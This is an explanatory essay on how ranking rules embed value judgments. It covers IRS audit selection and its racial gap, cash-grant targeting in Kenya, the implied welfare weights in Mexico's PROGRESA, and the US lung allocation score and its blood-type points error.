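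All these income groups are based on reported income. With perfect knowledge, the IRS would audit about 2% of the top tenth by reported income but about 4.5% of the top tenth by corrected income, because some of the biggest underpayers report too little income to appear in the top tenth.

### Wrong credits or all unpaid tax

Some people report so little of their income that they appear to qualify for the EITC. Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS's treatment of this group affects how often it audits Black taxpayers.

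The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from first name, surname and neighbourhood on 148 million returns for 2014. They used Bayes' rule to combine the three into a probability, b, that the taxpayer is Black, on the simplifying assumption that the three are unrelated within each racial group. One estimate of the Black audit rate weights each return by this probability:

Black audit rate = sum of (b × Y) / sum of b

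Y is 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 otherwise. The rate for everyone else uses 1 − b in place of b. This method understates the gap if Black taxpayers face more audits than other taxpayers with the same b. The researchers also fitted a straight line to audits against b, which overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, those with a higher b face more audits. North Carolina voter records, in which people state their race, indicated that both conditions hold, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

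The IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others by the weighted estimate, and 1.71% and 0.36% by the straight-line estimate. Black taxpayers were therefore audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Black taxpayers claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) more often, and EITC claimants are audited more, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap in the researchers' preferred breakdown. Another 70% to 73% comes from unequal audit rates between Black and other EITC claimants, though that share ranges from 32% to 83% in other reasonable breakdowns.

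The researchers then simulated a change of objective for EITC claimants, keeping the IRS's audit rate for them at 1.45%. The IRS uses the Dependent Database to find wrongly claimed refundable credits. In effect, this gives a dollar of credit claimed in error a weight of 1 and a dollar of other unpaid tax a weight of 0, though the government loses a dollar either way. The alternative objective, total underpayment, gives both a weight of 1. The audit rates in the table use the weighted estimate.

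| How EITC returns are ranked | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Underpaid tax found | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 2.99% | 1.04% | | |
| Predicted wrong credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.30bn | $13m |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.11bn | $134m |
| Wrong credits, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% | $3.98bn | $23m |
| Total underpayment, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.86bn | $99m |

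Counting all unpaid tax reverses the gap, because the returns selected under the two objectives contain different mistakes. The random audits found wrongly claimed dependants on an estimated 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of non-Black claimants' returns. One likely reason is that the rules often stop people from claiming the child of a live-in partner they have not married, and Black Americans marry at lower rates. The largest amounts of hidden business income were mostly on the returns of non-Black claimants. A wrong credit can cost the government only as much as the credit is worth, while hidden income has no such limit. Of the returns selected for predicted total underpayment, 93% had substantial business income, compared with 3% of those selected for predicted wrong credits.

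The IRS could also mix the two objectives. If it audited a random 42% of the returns on the predicted-credit list and a random 58% of those on the predicted-total list, both groups would be audited at a rate of about 1.45%. This estimate ignores returns that are on both lists. The agency would then have to defend equal audit rates as an objective.

The choice of objective explains only part of the gap. If the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits and audited the worst cases, the gap among EITC claimants would be 1.08 percentage points rather than the actual 1.96. Incomplete records probably explain part of the difference. Birth records lack information about the father for 53.6% of the children that Black taxpayers claim and 36.9% of those that others claim, which makes it harder for the system to identify eligible Black fathers.

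Predicting the chance of an error rather than its dollar amount had no consistent effect on the racial gap in audits. It raised the relative audit rate of Black claimants when the outcome was total underpayment and lowered it when the outcome was incorrect credits.

### What an audit costs

Auditing an EITC return costs the IRS an average of $369.70 if the return has substantial business income and $23.09 if it doesn't. Choosing audits by predicted total underpayment instead of predicted wrong credits would therefore raise the annual cost from $13 million to $134 million. It would also uncover another $1.8 billion in underpayment, or about $15 for each extra dollar spent, so it would yield much more net revenue.

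Ranking by wrong credits finds about $177 for every dollar spent, compared with about $31 when ranking by total underpayment. These figures assume that the IRS can find the errors at its usual cost. If costs are instead based on the hours examiners spend on random audits, which are far more thorough, the returns fall to about $20 and $10. Ranking by wrong credits then returns twice as much per dollar, rather than nearly six times as much.

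Black and colleagues found a similar reversal across the whole population. They set a budget of $125 million, their estimate of what the IRS spent on audits in an average year, and selected the returns with the highest predicted gain per dollar of cost. Nearly all the audits then fell on lower-income taxpayers, even under the models that predicted amounts, because an audit in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind. The researchers also tried ignoring cost and working down each model's list until the money ran out. Audits chosen by the random forest that predicted amounts then found $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for the one that predicted the chance of an error.

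Choosing audits by gain per dollar supposedly found $19 billion to $21 billion on the same budget. That figure looks too high, because the calculation combines the errors found in exhaustive random audits with the cost of ordinary audits, which are less thorough. An ordinary audit may be just a letter asking where a child lives, which is unlikely to uncover a hidden business.

The IRS's own decisions also help make audits of poorer people cheap. It conducts most of them by mail and treats a failure to reply as an admission of error. Black and colleagues cite a study of EITC mail audits in which up to 75% ended against the taxpayer because the letter was undeliverable or the reply was missing or inadequate. The IRS's costs also exclude the taxpayer's, which Elzayn and colleagues put at an average of $643 per mail audit, compared with the $23 that the IRS spends on a typical EITC case.

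### The case for each objective

Counting errors helps protect honest taxpayers from needless audits. Of about 1.1 million audits, roughly 39,000 would find no significant error if the random forest predicted the chance of such an error, compared with 262,000 if it predicted the dollar amount. Counting errors may also deter small-scale cheating, which people might think safe if the IRS pursued only large sums. But deterrence could also favour counting dollars, because high earners have little reason to fear an audit if almost nobody in the top fifth by income faces one. Black and colleagues leave deterrence to future work.

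Counting dollars raises more money for public services and puts more of the burden on people who can bear it, whereas a frozen refund can leave a poor family unable to pay the rent. But it also leads to more pointless audits and costs about $500 million, four times the assumed budget. These two studies suggest that total unpaid tax is the better objective if Congress will pay for the extra work. Otherwise, the IRS must either audit far fewer people or accept the bias towards cheap cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* likewise warns that emphasizing cost efficiency may raise revenue but lead to unexpected differences in how groups are treated.

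The argument for concentrating audits on credits is that much of the money goes to the wrong people. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that the share of EITC spending paid improperly rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, although many of the errors are honest mistakes about complicated rules. An audit before the refund goes out can stop a wrong payment, which saves the IRS from having to recover it later. There is also a political reason. In 1997 the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement in a deal with House Republicans that preserved the credit's funding.

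Federal law also requires agencies to measure improper payments. Elzayn and colleagues point out that the IRS must therefore audit some EITC returns at random, but that the law does not set the number of ordinary EITC audits. Congress does not require the agency to prioritize incorrect credits over other unpaid tax.

### What the IRS has changed

In a letter to Congress, the IRS (2023) promised substantially fewer mail audits focused on refundable credits. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the agency, found in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the division handling most of these cases started 86,521 EITC audits in fiscal 2024, down from 183,607 the year before. The division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107.

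Cutting the number of audits spares many people, but it does not by itself change whom the IRS audits first. If the IRS halves its EITC audits and ranks claimants as before, Black claimants may still face audits at about three times the rate of other claimants.

The IRS has also begun to change the ranking. In 2024 it introduced a new scoring model for EITC returns and developed two machine-learning trials. One tests a possible alternative to the Dependent Database for finding ineligible claims. The other, which began in August 2024, follows up Elzayn and colleagues' finding by selecting returns with doubtful business expenses and auditing them by mail. If mail audits work for these returns, they would weaken the cost argument for auditing poorer people. In the invented example, auditing the builder yields more per dollar spent than auditing the cleaner once the builder's audit costs less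 than about $111.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the racial gap in audit rates. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. Its officials said that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit. But "level" could mean the chance of an error, the dollars of credit wrongly claimed or the total tax unpaid, and each would produce a different list of taxpayers to audit.

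Audits in 2026 are likely to be relatively rare and mostly by mail, often prompted by mismatched income records or questions about credits and deductions, according to *Trump's No-IRS-Audit Deal Raises a Big Question*, from the personal finance publisher Kiplinger. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* also predicts that the IRS will pursue refundable credits as "low-hanging fruit", partly because those audits are cheap.

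## Cash grants in Kenya: the poorest or those who gain most

Most aid programmes rank households only by how poor they are. A charity that hands out cash at random can also learn how much the money helps different kinds of household. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) used a grant programme in rural Kenya to compare a ranking by poverty with one by how much each household would gain. The two lists had surprisingly few households in common.

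### Predicting poverty from a few facts

In a village where people farm, trade and take odd jobs, officials cannot look up anyone's income. Measuring what a household consumes is expensive, and the answers are hard to check. Many programmes therefore use a proxy means test. Officials survey a sample of households in detail, work out which easily observed facts go with low consumption, and use those facts to score the remaining households. The Kenyan study used 16 such facts, including household size, whether the person interviewed is a widow, the children's ages, ownership of livestock, land, a television or a radio, and the number of meals eaten the day before.

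Such a test predicts poverty, so even a perfectly accurate one can put the wrong households first if the objective is to do as much good as possible with each grant. In a working-paper version of the study, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) give the example of business training, which does nothing for somebody who cannot run a business. Cash is more flexible, but a household may need some land and several working adults to turn it into a lasting income. Households that lack these may be poor for that very reason. The clinics in Washington State faced a similar choice between ranking patients by risk and by benefit.

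### The grants and the experiment

The charity GiveDirectly, which Paul Niehaus co-founded, made the grants. A project summary, also called *Targeting impact versus deprivation*, describes one-time grants of about $1,000 each in an experiment covering 653 villages. Which villages received grants, and when, was random. Under a simple means test, 35% to 40% of households in the experiment's villages were eligible. The researchers surveyed 4,749 eligible households, both in villages that had received grants and in villages that had not. Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues (2017) had registered the targeting question in their analysis plan, *GE Effects of Cash Transfers*. They later dropped the plan's rule for choosing predictors because it was not well defined, and picked the 16 facts by hand before analysing anything. A list chosen by a statistical procedure gave similar results.

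The researchers needed to predict how much each member of a household would consume without a grant, and how much a grant would add to the household's total consumption. Nobody can observe both for the same household, because it either gets the grant or does not. They used a random forest for the first prediction and a generalized random forest for the second. The decision trees in a generalized random forest are built to separate households for which a grant has a large effect from those for which it has a small one. They estimate the effect by comparing households with and without grants. To test the method on data it had not been trained on, the researchers split the households into five parts, trained on four and predicted the fifth. They repeated the whole procedure 150 times with different splits.

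The researchers then divided the households in half twice, once by predicted poverty and once by predicted gain. If poverty and gain were unrelated, 50% of the poorest half would also be in the half with the larger predicted gains. The actual overlap was 26% for consumption, 26% for assets and 45% for income. All these households had already passed a means test, so the better-off half was still poor.

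Results for food were mixed. An index of food security, which counts skipped meals and nights spent hungry, rose slightly more in the poorest half than among the top gainers (0.14 against 0.12), but the difference is too small to be sure of. The researchers suspect that the index reflects food per person. Every household got the same sum, so larger families had less for each member. The grant raised a household's total food consumption by $73 a year in the poorest half and $131 among the top gainers.

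The main result also depends on household size. Households in the poorest half by consumption had three members on average, and the top gainers had six. Women headed 43% of households in the poorest half and 20% of those among the top gainers. A grant raised a household's yearly consumption by about $247 in the poorest half and $405 among the top gainers, in dollars adjusted for local prices. Divided by average household size, the gain was about $83 a person in the poorest half and $67 among the top gainers, so the poorest half gained more per person. The study uses the total gain from each grant, which is reasonable when grants are scarce and all the same size, but a programme that paid per person would face a different choice.

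### How strongly a planner favours the poor

To decide between the two lists, Haushofer and colleagues imagine a planner who wants the largest total of welfare, added up over all households and over time. For a household of n people who each consume y without a grant, and which would gain Δ altogether, the value of a grant is

n × [W(y + Δ/n) − W(y)]

W turns consumption into welfare. Their main version has the shape

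W(y) = −e^(−αy)

where α says how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as a person gets richer. Economists call α the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, because the same curve describes a person who dislikes gambles. At α = 0 they replace the curve with a straight line. A dollar then counts the same for everyone, and the planner simply picks the households that gain most. At higher values of α, each person's next dollar carries a welfare weight proportional to e^(−αy), which is larger for the poor. A welfare weight is the value placed on a gain to one person relative to the same gain to another.

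In an invented example, two people live alone and there is money to give a grant to one of them. A widow consumes $400 a year, and a grant would raise that by $100. A shopkeeper consumes $800 a year, and a grant would let him buy more stock and raise that by $200. The table gives the value of each person's gain, measured by how many extra dollars would be worth as much to someone who consumes $400 a year.

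| α | Widow's gain | Shopkeeper's gain | Who gets the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | **200** | Shopkeeper |
| 0.0005 | 98 | **156** | Shopkeeper |
| 0.0010 | 95 | **122** | Shopkeeper |
| 0.0020 | **91** | 74 | Widow |
| 0.0075 | **70** | 5 | Widow |

The widow goes ahead of the shopkeeper once α rises above about 0.00155. Her figure falls as α rises because her hundredth dollar is worth a little less than her first, but his falls much faster. If he also gained $100, she would go first at any α above zero.

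### When the poorest half becomes the best half

The researchers did this calculation for the whole sample, giving the planner enough grants for half the households. Each cell below shows the share of the poorest half that the planner picks, then the share of the top gainers.

| α | Consumption | Assets | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% / 100% | 26% / 100% | 45% / 100% |
| 0.0005 | 43% / 79% | 49% / 74% | 51% / 94% |
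| 0.0010 | 54% / 68% | 63% / 61% | 54% / 89% |
| 0.0075 | 91% / 35% | 92% / 34% | 74% / 70% |
| 0.0150 | 96% / 29% | 96% / 30% | 81% / 63% |

The planner does not choose exactly the poorest half at any of these values. For consumption, the choice comes close at 0.0075 and very close at 0.015, where the researchers could not statistically rule out an overlap above 95%. For income, the planner still leaves out about a fifth of the poorest at 0.015. For assets, the planner already picks slightly more of the poorest half than of the top gainers at 0.0010. The first printing of the article labelled this row 0.010, ten times too high, and the American Economic Review's *Erratum* (2025) corrects it.

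The published article concludes that selecting on poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". That wording is fair for an α of 0.0075 if we judge α by how it weighs money given to different people. The poorest half consumed roughly $400 a year less per person than the top gainers, and across that gap an α of 0.0075 makes a dollar to the poorer person worth 20 times as much. At 0.0010 it is worth 1.5 times as much, and at 0.015 about 400 times. Judged by attitude to risk, 0.0075 sounds like ordinary caution, since a person with that α would value a coin toss for $100 or nothing at $41. The first description fits better here because the planner is dividing money between people, not gambling with it. The working paper made a stronger claim, that the planner picked at least as many top gainers as poorest households at every α up to 0.015, but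 the published figures no longer support it.

Another common welfare curve is logarithmic, so a 10% rise in consumption counts the same for everyone. With that curve, the planner picks 43% of the poorest half and 78% of the top gainers, much as it does when α is 0.0005. Even with a far more curved version, in which doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a sixteenth, the planner picks only 64% of the poorest half.

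An earlier study in Indonesia gives some evidence of what villagers themselves would choose. Communities there had ranked their own households for a small cash transfer, and Haushofer and colleagues found that an α of about 0.0004 best explained those rankings. The rankings also gave households with children 17% to 29% more weight than others at the same level of consumption, and households headed by widows 47% to 60% more. Applying these weights to the Kenyan households moved the planner's list towards the poorest half, but the list still held more of the top gainers. The calculation assumes the transfer was equally useful to every Indonesian household, so it cannot separate sympathy for widows from a belief that they would make better use of the money.

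### Gains are harder to predict than poverty

The tables so far treat the predicted gains as exact. In the version where a statistical procedure chose the predictors, the poorest half consumed $412 less per person than the top gainers, with a 95% confidence interval of $357 to $468. The poorest half also gained $89 less from a grant, but the interval for that difference runs from $241 less to $65 more. The survey therefore measures the difference in poverty quite precisely, but the poorest may gain just as much from a grant.

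Simpler methods did worse. Ordinary linear regression predicted an average gain of $821 for the households it ranked as top gainers, but they gained $351, hardly more than the $335 in its poorest half. With lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, the households predicted to gain most gained slightly less than the poorest half ($314 against $322). A programme that relied on either method would turn away poor households for predicted gains that would mostly not occur. It would also need a trial in which some households go without the grant, whereas a proxy means test needs only a survey.

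The working paper cites a study of cash transfers in Niger that found no trade-off between choosing the poorest and choosing those who gain most. In Malawi, however, village chiefs who handed out farm supplies tended to favour households that could use them productively, more than a strict means test would have.

The list also changes with the choice of outcome, such as consumption or income. The time horizon could matter too. A family that spends its grant on cattle may eat no better this year but much better in three years. Haushofer and colleagues average the gains over the period they observed, reasoning that programmes usually choose recipients again every few years. Within that period the horizon made little difference, because the same households tended to gain in consumption, assets and income. Their data would not capture benefits that take decades to appear, such as those to a child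 who is better fed.

Grants also help recipients' neighbours. An earlier study of the same programme estimated that each dollar transferred added about $2.50 to the local economy. If neighbours gain more when the recipient gains more, the case for choosing the households that gain most is stronger. The researchers looked for households whose grants would benefit others more but could not reliably identify any.

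### Working backwards from Mexico's ranking

A planner with a known α can produce a list, but few governments have written down an α. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) start from the list and infer the weights that would justify it, called implied weights. They study PROGRESA, which the Mexican government launched in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month (then about $20) if they saw doctors or sent their children to school, and about 99% met these conditions.

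PROGRESA ranked households by a proxy means test. Officials first used income per person to classify each household as poor or not poor, then fitted a score that reproduced this classification from facts such as occupation, housing materials and indigenous language. Village meetings reviewed the results and changed a few. The rollout was also an experiment. Of 506 villages, 320 chosen at random joined in the summer of 1998, and the other 186 waited until 2000.

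A programme may give a group high priority because it values the group's members more or because they gain more from the money. To separate these explanations, Björkegren and colleagues first used the experiment to predict each household's gains on three outcomes. Consumption rose by about 16% on average, young children were ill slightly less often, and school attendance hardly changed. Consumption rose considerably more in Indigenous households than in others.

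The second step assumes that the ranking follows a formula like this one:

value of paying a household = welfare weight × (1 + b1 × consumption gain + b2 × change in sick days + b3 × change in missed school days)

The 1 stands for the value of making the payment, regardless of its effects. The welfare weight depends on the household's income and size, the age and schooling of its head, and whether the household is indigenous. The model treats the ranking as a series of picks, the first from all 7,767 households, the second from those left, and so on. The household with the highest value is the most likely to be picked each time, but the model allows for error. The researchers chose the weights that made the actual ranking most probable.

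A group can rank high without being favoured. Suppose that an indigenous household would gain 0.3 in consumption, measured in logarithms, and a non-indigenous one 0.1, with no other changes. The estimate for b1 is about 6, so the brackets come to 2.8 and 1.6. The indigenous household ranks first if both have the same welfare weight, and would still rank first if its weight were 17% lower.

This is close to what Björkegren and colleagues found. The score put indigenous households about 60% higher in the ranking than otherwise similar ones, yet their implied welfare weight was about 17% lower. That second figure turns positive if the researchers measure consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or use only the split between eligible and ineligible households. The safer conclusion, which holds in both of those versions, is that the weight is much smaller than the ranking alone would suggest.

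Other weights were more stable. A household with 10% more income had a weight about 2% lower, and each additional member raised the weight by about 10%. Households whose head had finished middle school had roughly half the weight of those whose head had not. In 2003 the government expanded the programme and revised the score. The revised score implied a slightly positive weight for indigenous households and a weaker preference for low incomes.

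The weights on outcomes need more care, because families decide how to spend the money. If officials trusted those decisions, they would have no reason to rank a family higher for consuming its grant than for saving it, and b1 would be zero. An estimate well above zero suggests paternalism, in that the ranking gives consumption more weight than the families do. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) suggest in a later summary, *The hidden values in government policy decisions*, that the programme's designers may have worried that parents were spending too little on their children. On average, about 55% of the implied value of a payment came from making it, regardless of its effects, 45% from the rise in consumption, and less than 1% from health and schooling, although official documents named both as aims.

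The researchers surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 to compare these weights with public opinion. Respondents also wanted to give consumption more weight than families themselves would. But they gave indigenous households a small positive weight and cared more about children's illness than the ranking implied.

### Changing the weights on the Mexican data

Björkegren and colleagues then used the gains and weights to rank the same people again as if only one outcome mattered. They kept the estimated welfare weights on households.

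| Objective | Who moves up, other things equal | Typical monthly consumption per person | School days missed per child | Sick days per young child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 1999 score | Poorer households | 122 pesos | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Consumption only | Poorer households | **124 pesos** | 0.172 | 0.651 |
| Schooling only | Richer households | 121 pesos | **0.146** | 0.641 |
| Child health only | Richer households | 121 pesos | 0.172 | **0.600** |

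If only schooling counted, richer households would come first, even with welfare weights that favour the poor. Average consumption hardly changes from row to row, although different households rank highest. The schooling row is the least reliable because PROGRESA's average effect on missed school days was indistinguishable from zero, so some of the apparent differences between households may be noise. The averages in the table also come from the same predictions that produced the rankings. Björkegren and colleagues used linear regression for these estimates, the method that exaggerated gains in Kenya, but they obtained similar results with causal forests, which are closely related to the method in the Kenyan study.

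### What implied weights assume

Welfare weights alone could explain any ranking, even if gains played no part. To separate the two, the method needs at least one fact that affects how much a household gains but not how much weight the programme gives it. Economists call this requirement an exclusion restriction. Björkegren and colleagues use the detailed make-up of the household, such as how many women aged 20 to 34 live in it. Officials seem unlikely to have valued a child's welfare differently depending on that number. If they did, or if the number is linked to a hardship that they could see but the survey did not record, the method will attribute the ranking to the wrong weight. An analyst who doubts the assumption can fix one set of weights, for instance by counting all households equally, and solve for the rest.

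The method also counts only what the survey measured. It treats every other effect of the programme, including long-term investment, as absent or worthless. If an analyst leaves out a characteristic that influenced the ranking, its influence shows up in the weight on a correlated characteristic. For example, a preference for one ethnic group could look like a preference for a certain income.

PROGRESA's designers wrote the score before the experiment, so they could not have known the gains. They built it to predict low income, and there is no sign that anyone weighed a sick day against a peso. The implied weights therefore describe the rule, not its designers' values. Björkegren and colleagues accept that policymakers may have expected different effects, and say that policymakers could revise the policy once they see the results. The weights are useful for that even if nobody held the values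 they imply. Outsiders such as a local charity could also use the method to work out the values implied by a proposed vaccine plan and present them at a public hearing.

### A claim that does not depend on gain

Both studies assume that gains matter and differ only in the direction of the calculation. Many people would say instead that the poorest have the first claim on help, however little it changes for them. Raising α does not quite capture this view, which requires strict priority classes. At an α of 0.015, one dollar for the widow outweighs any gain to the shopkeeper, but it does not outweigh $200 each for seven shopkeepers, because the planner adds their gains together. And if the grant would do nothing for the widow, the planner gives her nothing at any α.

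One argument for putting the poorest first is fairness. A widow with no land and no access to credit may gain little from a grant because she lacks them, so a ranking by gain counts her disadvantages against her. The usual reply is that ignoring gains also harms poor people who would have benefited more, and who in Kenya often lived in large families with many children.

The working paper suggests giving cash to the households that can do most with it and using a separate programme to remove whatever holds the poorest back. Where both programmes exist, this would answer much of the objection to ranking by gain. If the cash grant is the only help available, ranking by gain leaves many of the poorest households with nothing.

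## Donor lungs in the United States: a published set of weights

Mexico's officials never published weights for PROGRESA, so researchers had to infer them from the ranking. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the US rules for sharing organs, publishes its weights and formulas for donor lungs, so anyone can work out what happens when one of them changes. OPTN introduced the present kind of score on 9 March 2023 and has changed it twice since then.

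*A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* reports that in 2024 doctors added 3,710 people to the waiting list, surgeons carried out 3,340 transplants, and nearly 1,000 people were left waiting. For each donor, a computer ranks the suitable candidates in a list called a match run. A local procurement organisation, which recovers the organs, must offer the lungs to the first candidate's hospital, then to the second's, and so on until one accepts.

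### The circles before the score

Until 2023 the ranking used strict priority classes. Candidates whose hospital was within 250 nautical miles of the donor's came before everyone farther away, however ill. (All distances here are in nautical miles, about 15% longer than ordinary miles.) Within the same distance range, candidates with the donor's blood type came before those with a merely compatible one. Illness affected the order only among candidates in the same distance and blood-type class, through a Lung Allocation Score from 0 to 100 that gave the risk of dying on the waiting list twice the weight of survival after a transplant.

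In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) worked out the weights these rules implied. They used 6,466 match runs for adult donors from 2018 and, like the PROGRESA study, treated each ranking as a series of picks. Being 143 miles closer to the donor counted the same as 25 points of illness score, and having the same blood type as the donor counted the same as being 288 miles closer. At these rates, a difference of 575 miles outweighed the full 100 points of illness score.

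A weighted sum with these implied weights reproduced the old rankings closely overall, with a rank correlation above 0.9, but departed from them at the edges of the circles. Under the old rules, a candidate 200 miles away with an illness score of 50 ranked above one 251 miles away with a score of 90. The weighted sum put the second candidate first, by 2.85 to 1.61. OPTN adopted a points system largely to remove these edges.

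### The original weights

The new Composite Allocation Score has a maximum of 100 points.

| Part of the score | What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Survival while waiting | Short expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | Long expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Biology | Blood type (5), antibodies (5) or height (5) that rules out many donors | 15 |
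| Patient access | Being under 18 (20), having once been a living organ donor (5) | 25 |
| Placement efficiency | Nearness to the donor hospital, for travel cost (5) and for time and other practical reasons (5) | 10 |

The two survival parts have equal weights but very different scales. If d is the number of days that a candidate can expect to live during the next year without a transplant, then

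waiting points = 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

This curve gives most of its points to people close to death. A candidate with an expected 100 days gets 9.7 points, and one with 30 days gets about 19. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 328 days for adults on the list in 2023 and early 2024, which earns only 0.4 points. Points for survival after a transplant rise in a straight line. The median candidate gets 19.6 of them, and one standard deviation is worth 1.4 points. So neither of the 25% weights makes much difference between two typical adults, and a few points for blood type or distance can decide who ranks higher. When one candidate is dying and the other is a typical adult, urgency usually outweighs everything except being a child.

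### How the committee chose them

OPTN's Lung Transplantation Committee first asked people with a stake in lung transplants to compare the goals with one another, one of several ways to learn transplant weights from surveys. Erika Lease, a lung physician who chaired the committee at the time, also describes an interactive tool for the public in *Changes in Lung Allocation*. Users could change the weights and see how the order of a match run changed, or enter the clinical details of two candidates and see who came first. They could also try different rating scales, the curves that turn a fact such as distance into points.

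The committee used simulation to decide how much urgency, survival after transplant and efficiency should count. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues tested six sets of weights on the candidates who were on the list in 2018 and 2019 (*Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, 2022). They kept biology at 15% and patient access at 25%.

| Efficiency | Survival while waiting | Survival after transplant | Deaths on the waiting list over two years | Median distance from donor to recipient |
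|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old circles | | | 435 | 195 miles |
| **10%** | **25%** | **25%** | **260** | **353 miles** |
| 15% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 269 | 283 miles |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 280 | 236 miles |
| 10% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 231 | 345 miles |
| 15% | 30% | 15% | 236 | 288 miles |
| 20% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 247 | 245 miles |

The committee chose the weights in bold. Counting urgency twice as much as survival after transplant would have prevented another 29 simulated deaths. The committee accepted those deaths so that more lungs would go to people likely to live long with them. The simulation shows little of that benefit, since between 23.4% and 24.1% of recipients died within two years under every set of weights. However, Valapour and colleagues did not have the data to follow recipients for the full five years. The share of transplants going to people aged 65 or over fell from 36% under the old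 circles to between 30% and 33% under the new scores.

Lungs would also travel much farther. In the simulation, the share of transplants using lungs from 500 miles away or more rose from 14% to 37%. Valapour and colleagues warned that this would cost more and could strain the organisations that recover organs.

### The blood type error

Patients with blood type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, but patients of any blood type can accept type O lungs. The old rules protected type O patients by putting them first for type O lungs among candidates at the same distance. The new score replaced that protection with points, and the simulation predicted that the transplant rate for type O patients would rise by about a fifth or more. Instead, their transplants fell from 308 in the three months before the change to 276 in the three months after it, while transplants rose for patients of every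 other blood type.

Lyden and colleagues explain that the simulation had let type O candidates match with donors of any blood type, so it showed them receiving lungs that their bodies would have rejected. The same error affected all six sets of weights, so the comparisons among them may still be roughly right, but the committee had relied on a model that got the direction of the effect on type O patients wrong.

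The points themselves were also far too small. The published weight on blood type was 5%, yet a type O candidate received only 0.455 points. That figure fits the steep curve that the score uses for antibodies and height:

points = 5 × (100^p − 1) / 99

Here p is the share of donors whom the candidate cannot accept. For type O it is about half, and 100^0.5 is 10, so a type O candidate got 9/99 of the five points. A candidate would have received all five only if their blood type matched no donors. In practice, blood type had less than a tenth of its stated weight.

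On 27 September 2023 OPTN raised the points for type O to 5, for type B from 0.244 to 2.238, and for type A from 0.045 to 0.303. Type AB patients, who can accept lungs from donors of any blood type, stayed at zero. The published weight for blood type remained 5%, so comparing the lists of weights before and after would not reveal the correction.

Lyden and colleagues compared the 201 days before the correction with the 201 days after it. After adjustment for urgency, expected survival, height, antibodies and hospital, the transplant rate for type O candidates rose by 29% (95% confidence interval, 13% to 47%). It rose from 40% to 52% of the rate for type A candidates.

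The researchers then estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had been in force from the start. They applied the earlier transplant rates, and then the later ones, to the 2,803 adults on the list in the earlier period. Deaths in the table include people whose doctors took them off the list because they had become too ill.

| Blood type | Candidates | Transplants at earlier rates | Transplants at later rates | Deaths at earlier rates | Deaths at later rates |
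|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 1,371 | 696.3 | **754.1** | 62.7 | **58.1** |
| A | 1,023 | **727.6** | 679.1 | **30.8** | 34.9 |
| B | 319 | **227.6** | 218.1 | **9.0** | 9.7 |
| AB | 90 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All | 2,803 | 1,724.7 | 1,724.7 | 104.5 | 104.6 |

Type O candidates receive 57.8 more transplants and type A candidates receive 48.5 fewer. Total deaths stay almost the same, with 4.6 fewer among type O candidates and 4.8 more among types A and B.

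These are modelled rates applied to fixed data. Lyden and colleagues did not re-run the matches with new points, so this table does not show which type A patient would have lost a place. They scaled the later rates to keep the total number of transplants constant, and assumed that the remaining differences between the two periods came from the new points and not from a change in donors. There were more type O donors from February 2024, but the results were much the same when the researchers used only the first four months of each period, which ended before the increase.

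The model's design helps explain why the number of deaths stayed steady. In the model, a candidate's risk of dying depends on urgency and expected survival after transplant, and blood type has no effect of its own. Moving a fixed number of transplants between groups of similarly ill people could therefore hardly change the total. The correction is easier to defend as fairness to people with fewer possible donors than as a way to save lives.

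The correction also helped shorter candidates, although the points for height had not changed. Before the correction, candidates 175 cm tall received transplants at 1.65 times the rate of those 160 cm tall. Afterwards the ratio was 1.42. Lyden and colleagues point out that changing one part of a composite score alters the effect of all the others, sometimes in unexpected directions.

### Raising the weight on nearness

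Early results for the score as a whole were good. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list since 2023, though patients with type O blood remain at a disadvantage. In October 2025 the committee was planning further help for these patients, but the OPTN Board told it to deal with a different problem first.

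In 2024, procurement organisations skipped people on the list when allocating about 15% of lungs. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, linked this to the 2023 score. The old circles had grouped nearby hospitals at the top of each list. After the circles were removed, the median number of transplant programmes among the first 25 candidates rose from about 8 to 15, according to the OPTN (2025) minutes of 30 October. The first hospital has an hour to answer and each later candidate's hospital has half an hour, so working through 20 candidates can take around 11 hours. An organisation in a hurry may go straight to a hospital it expects to accept.

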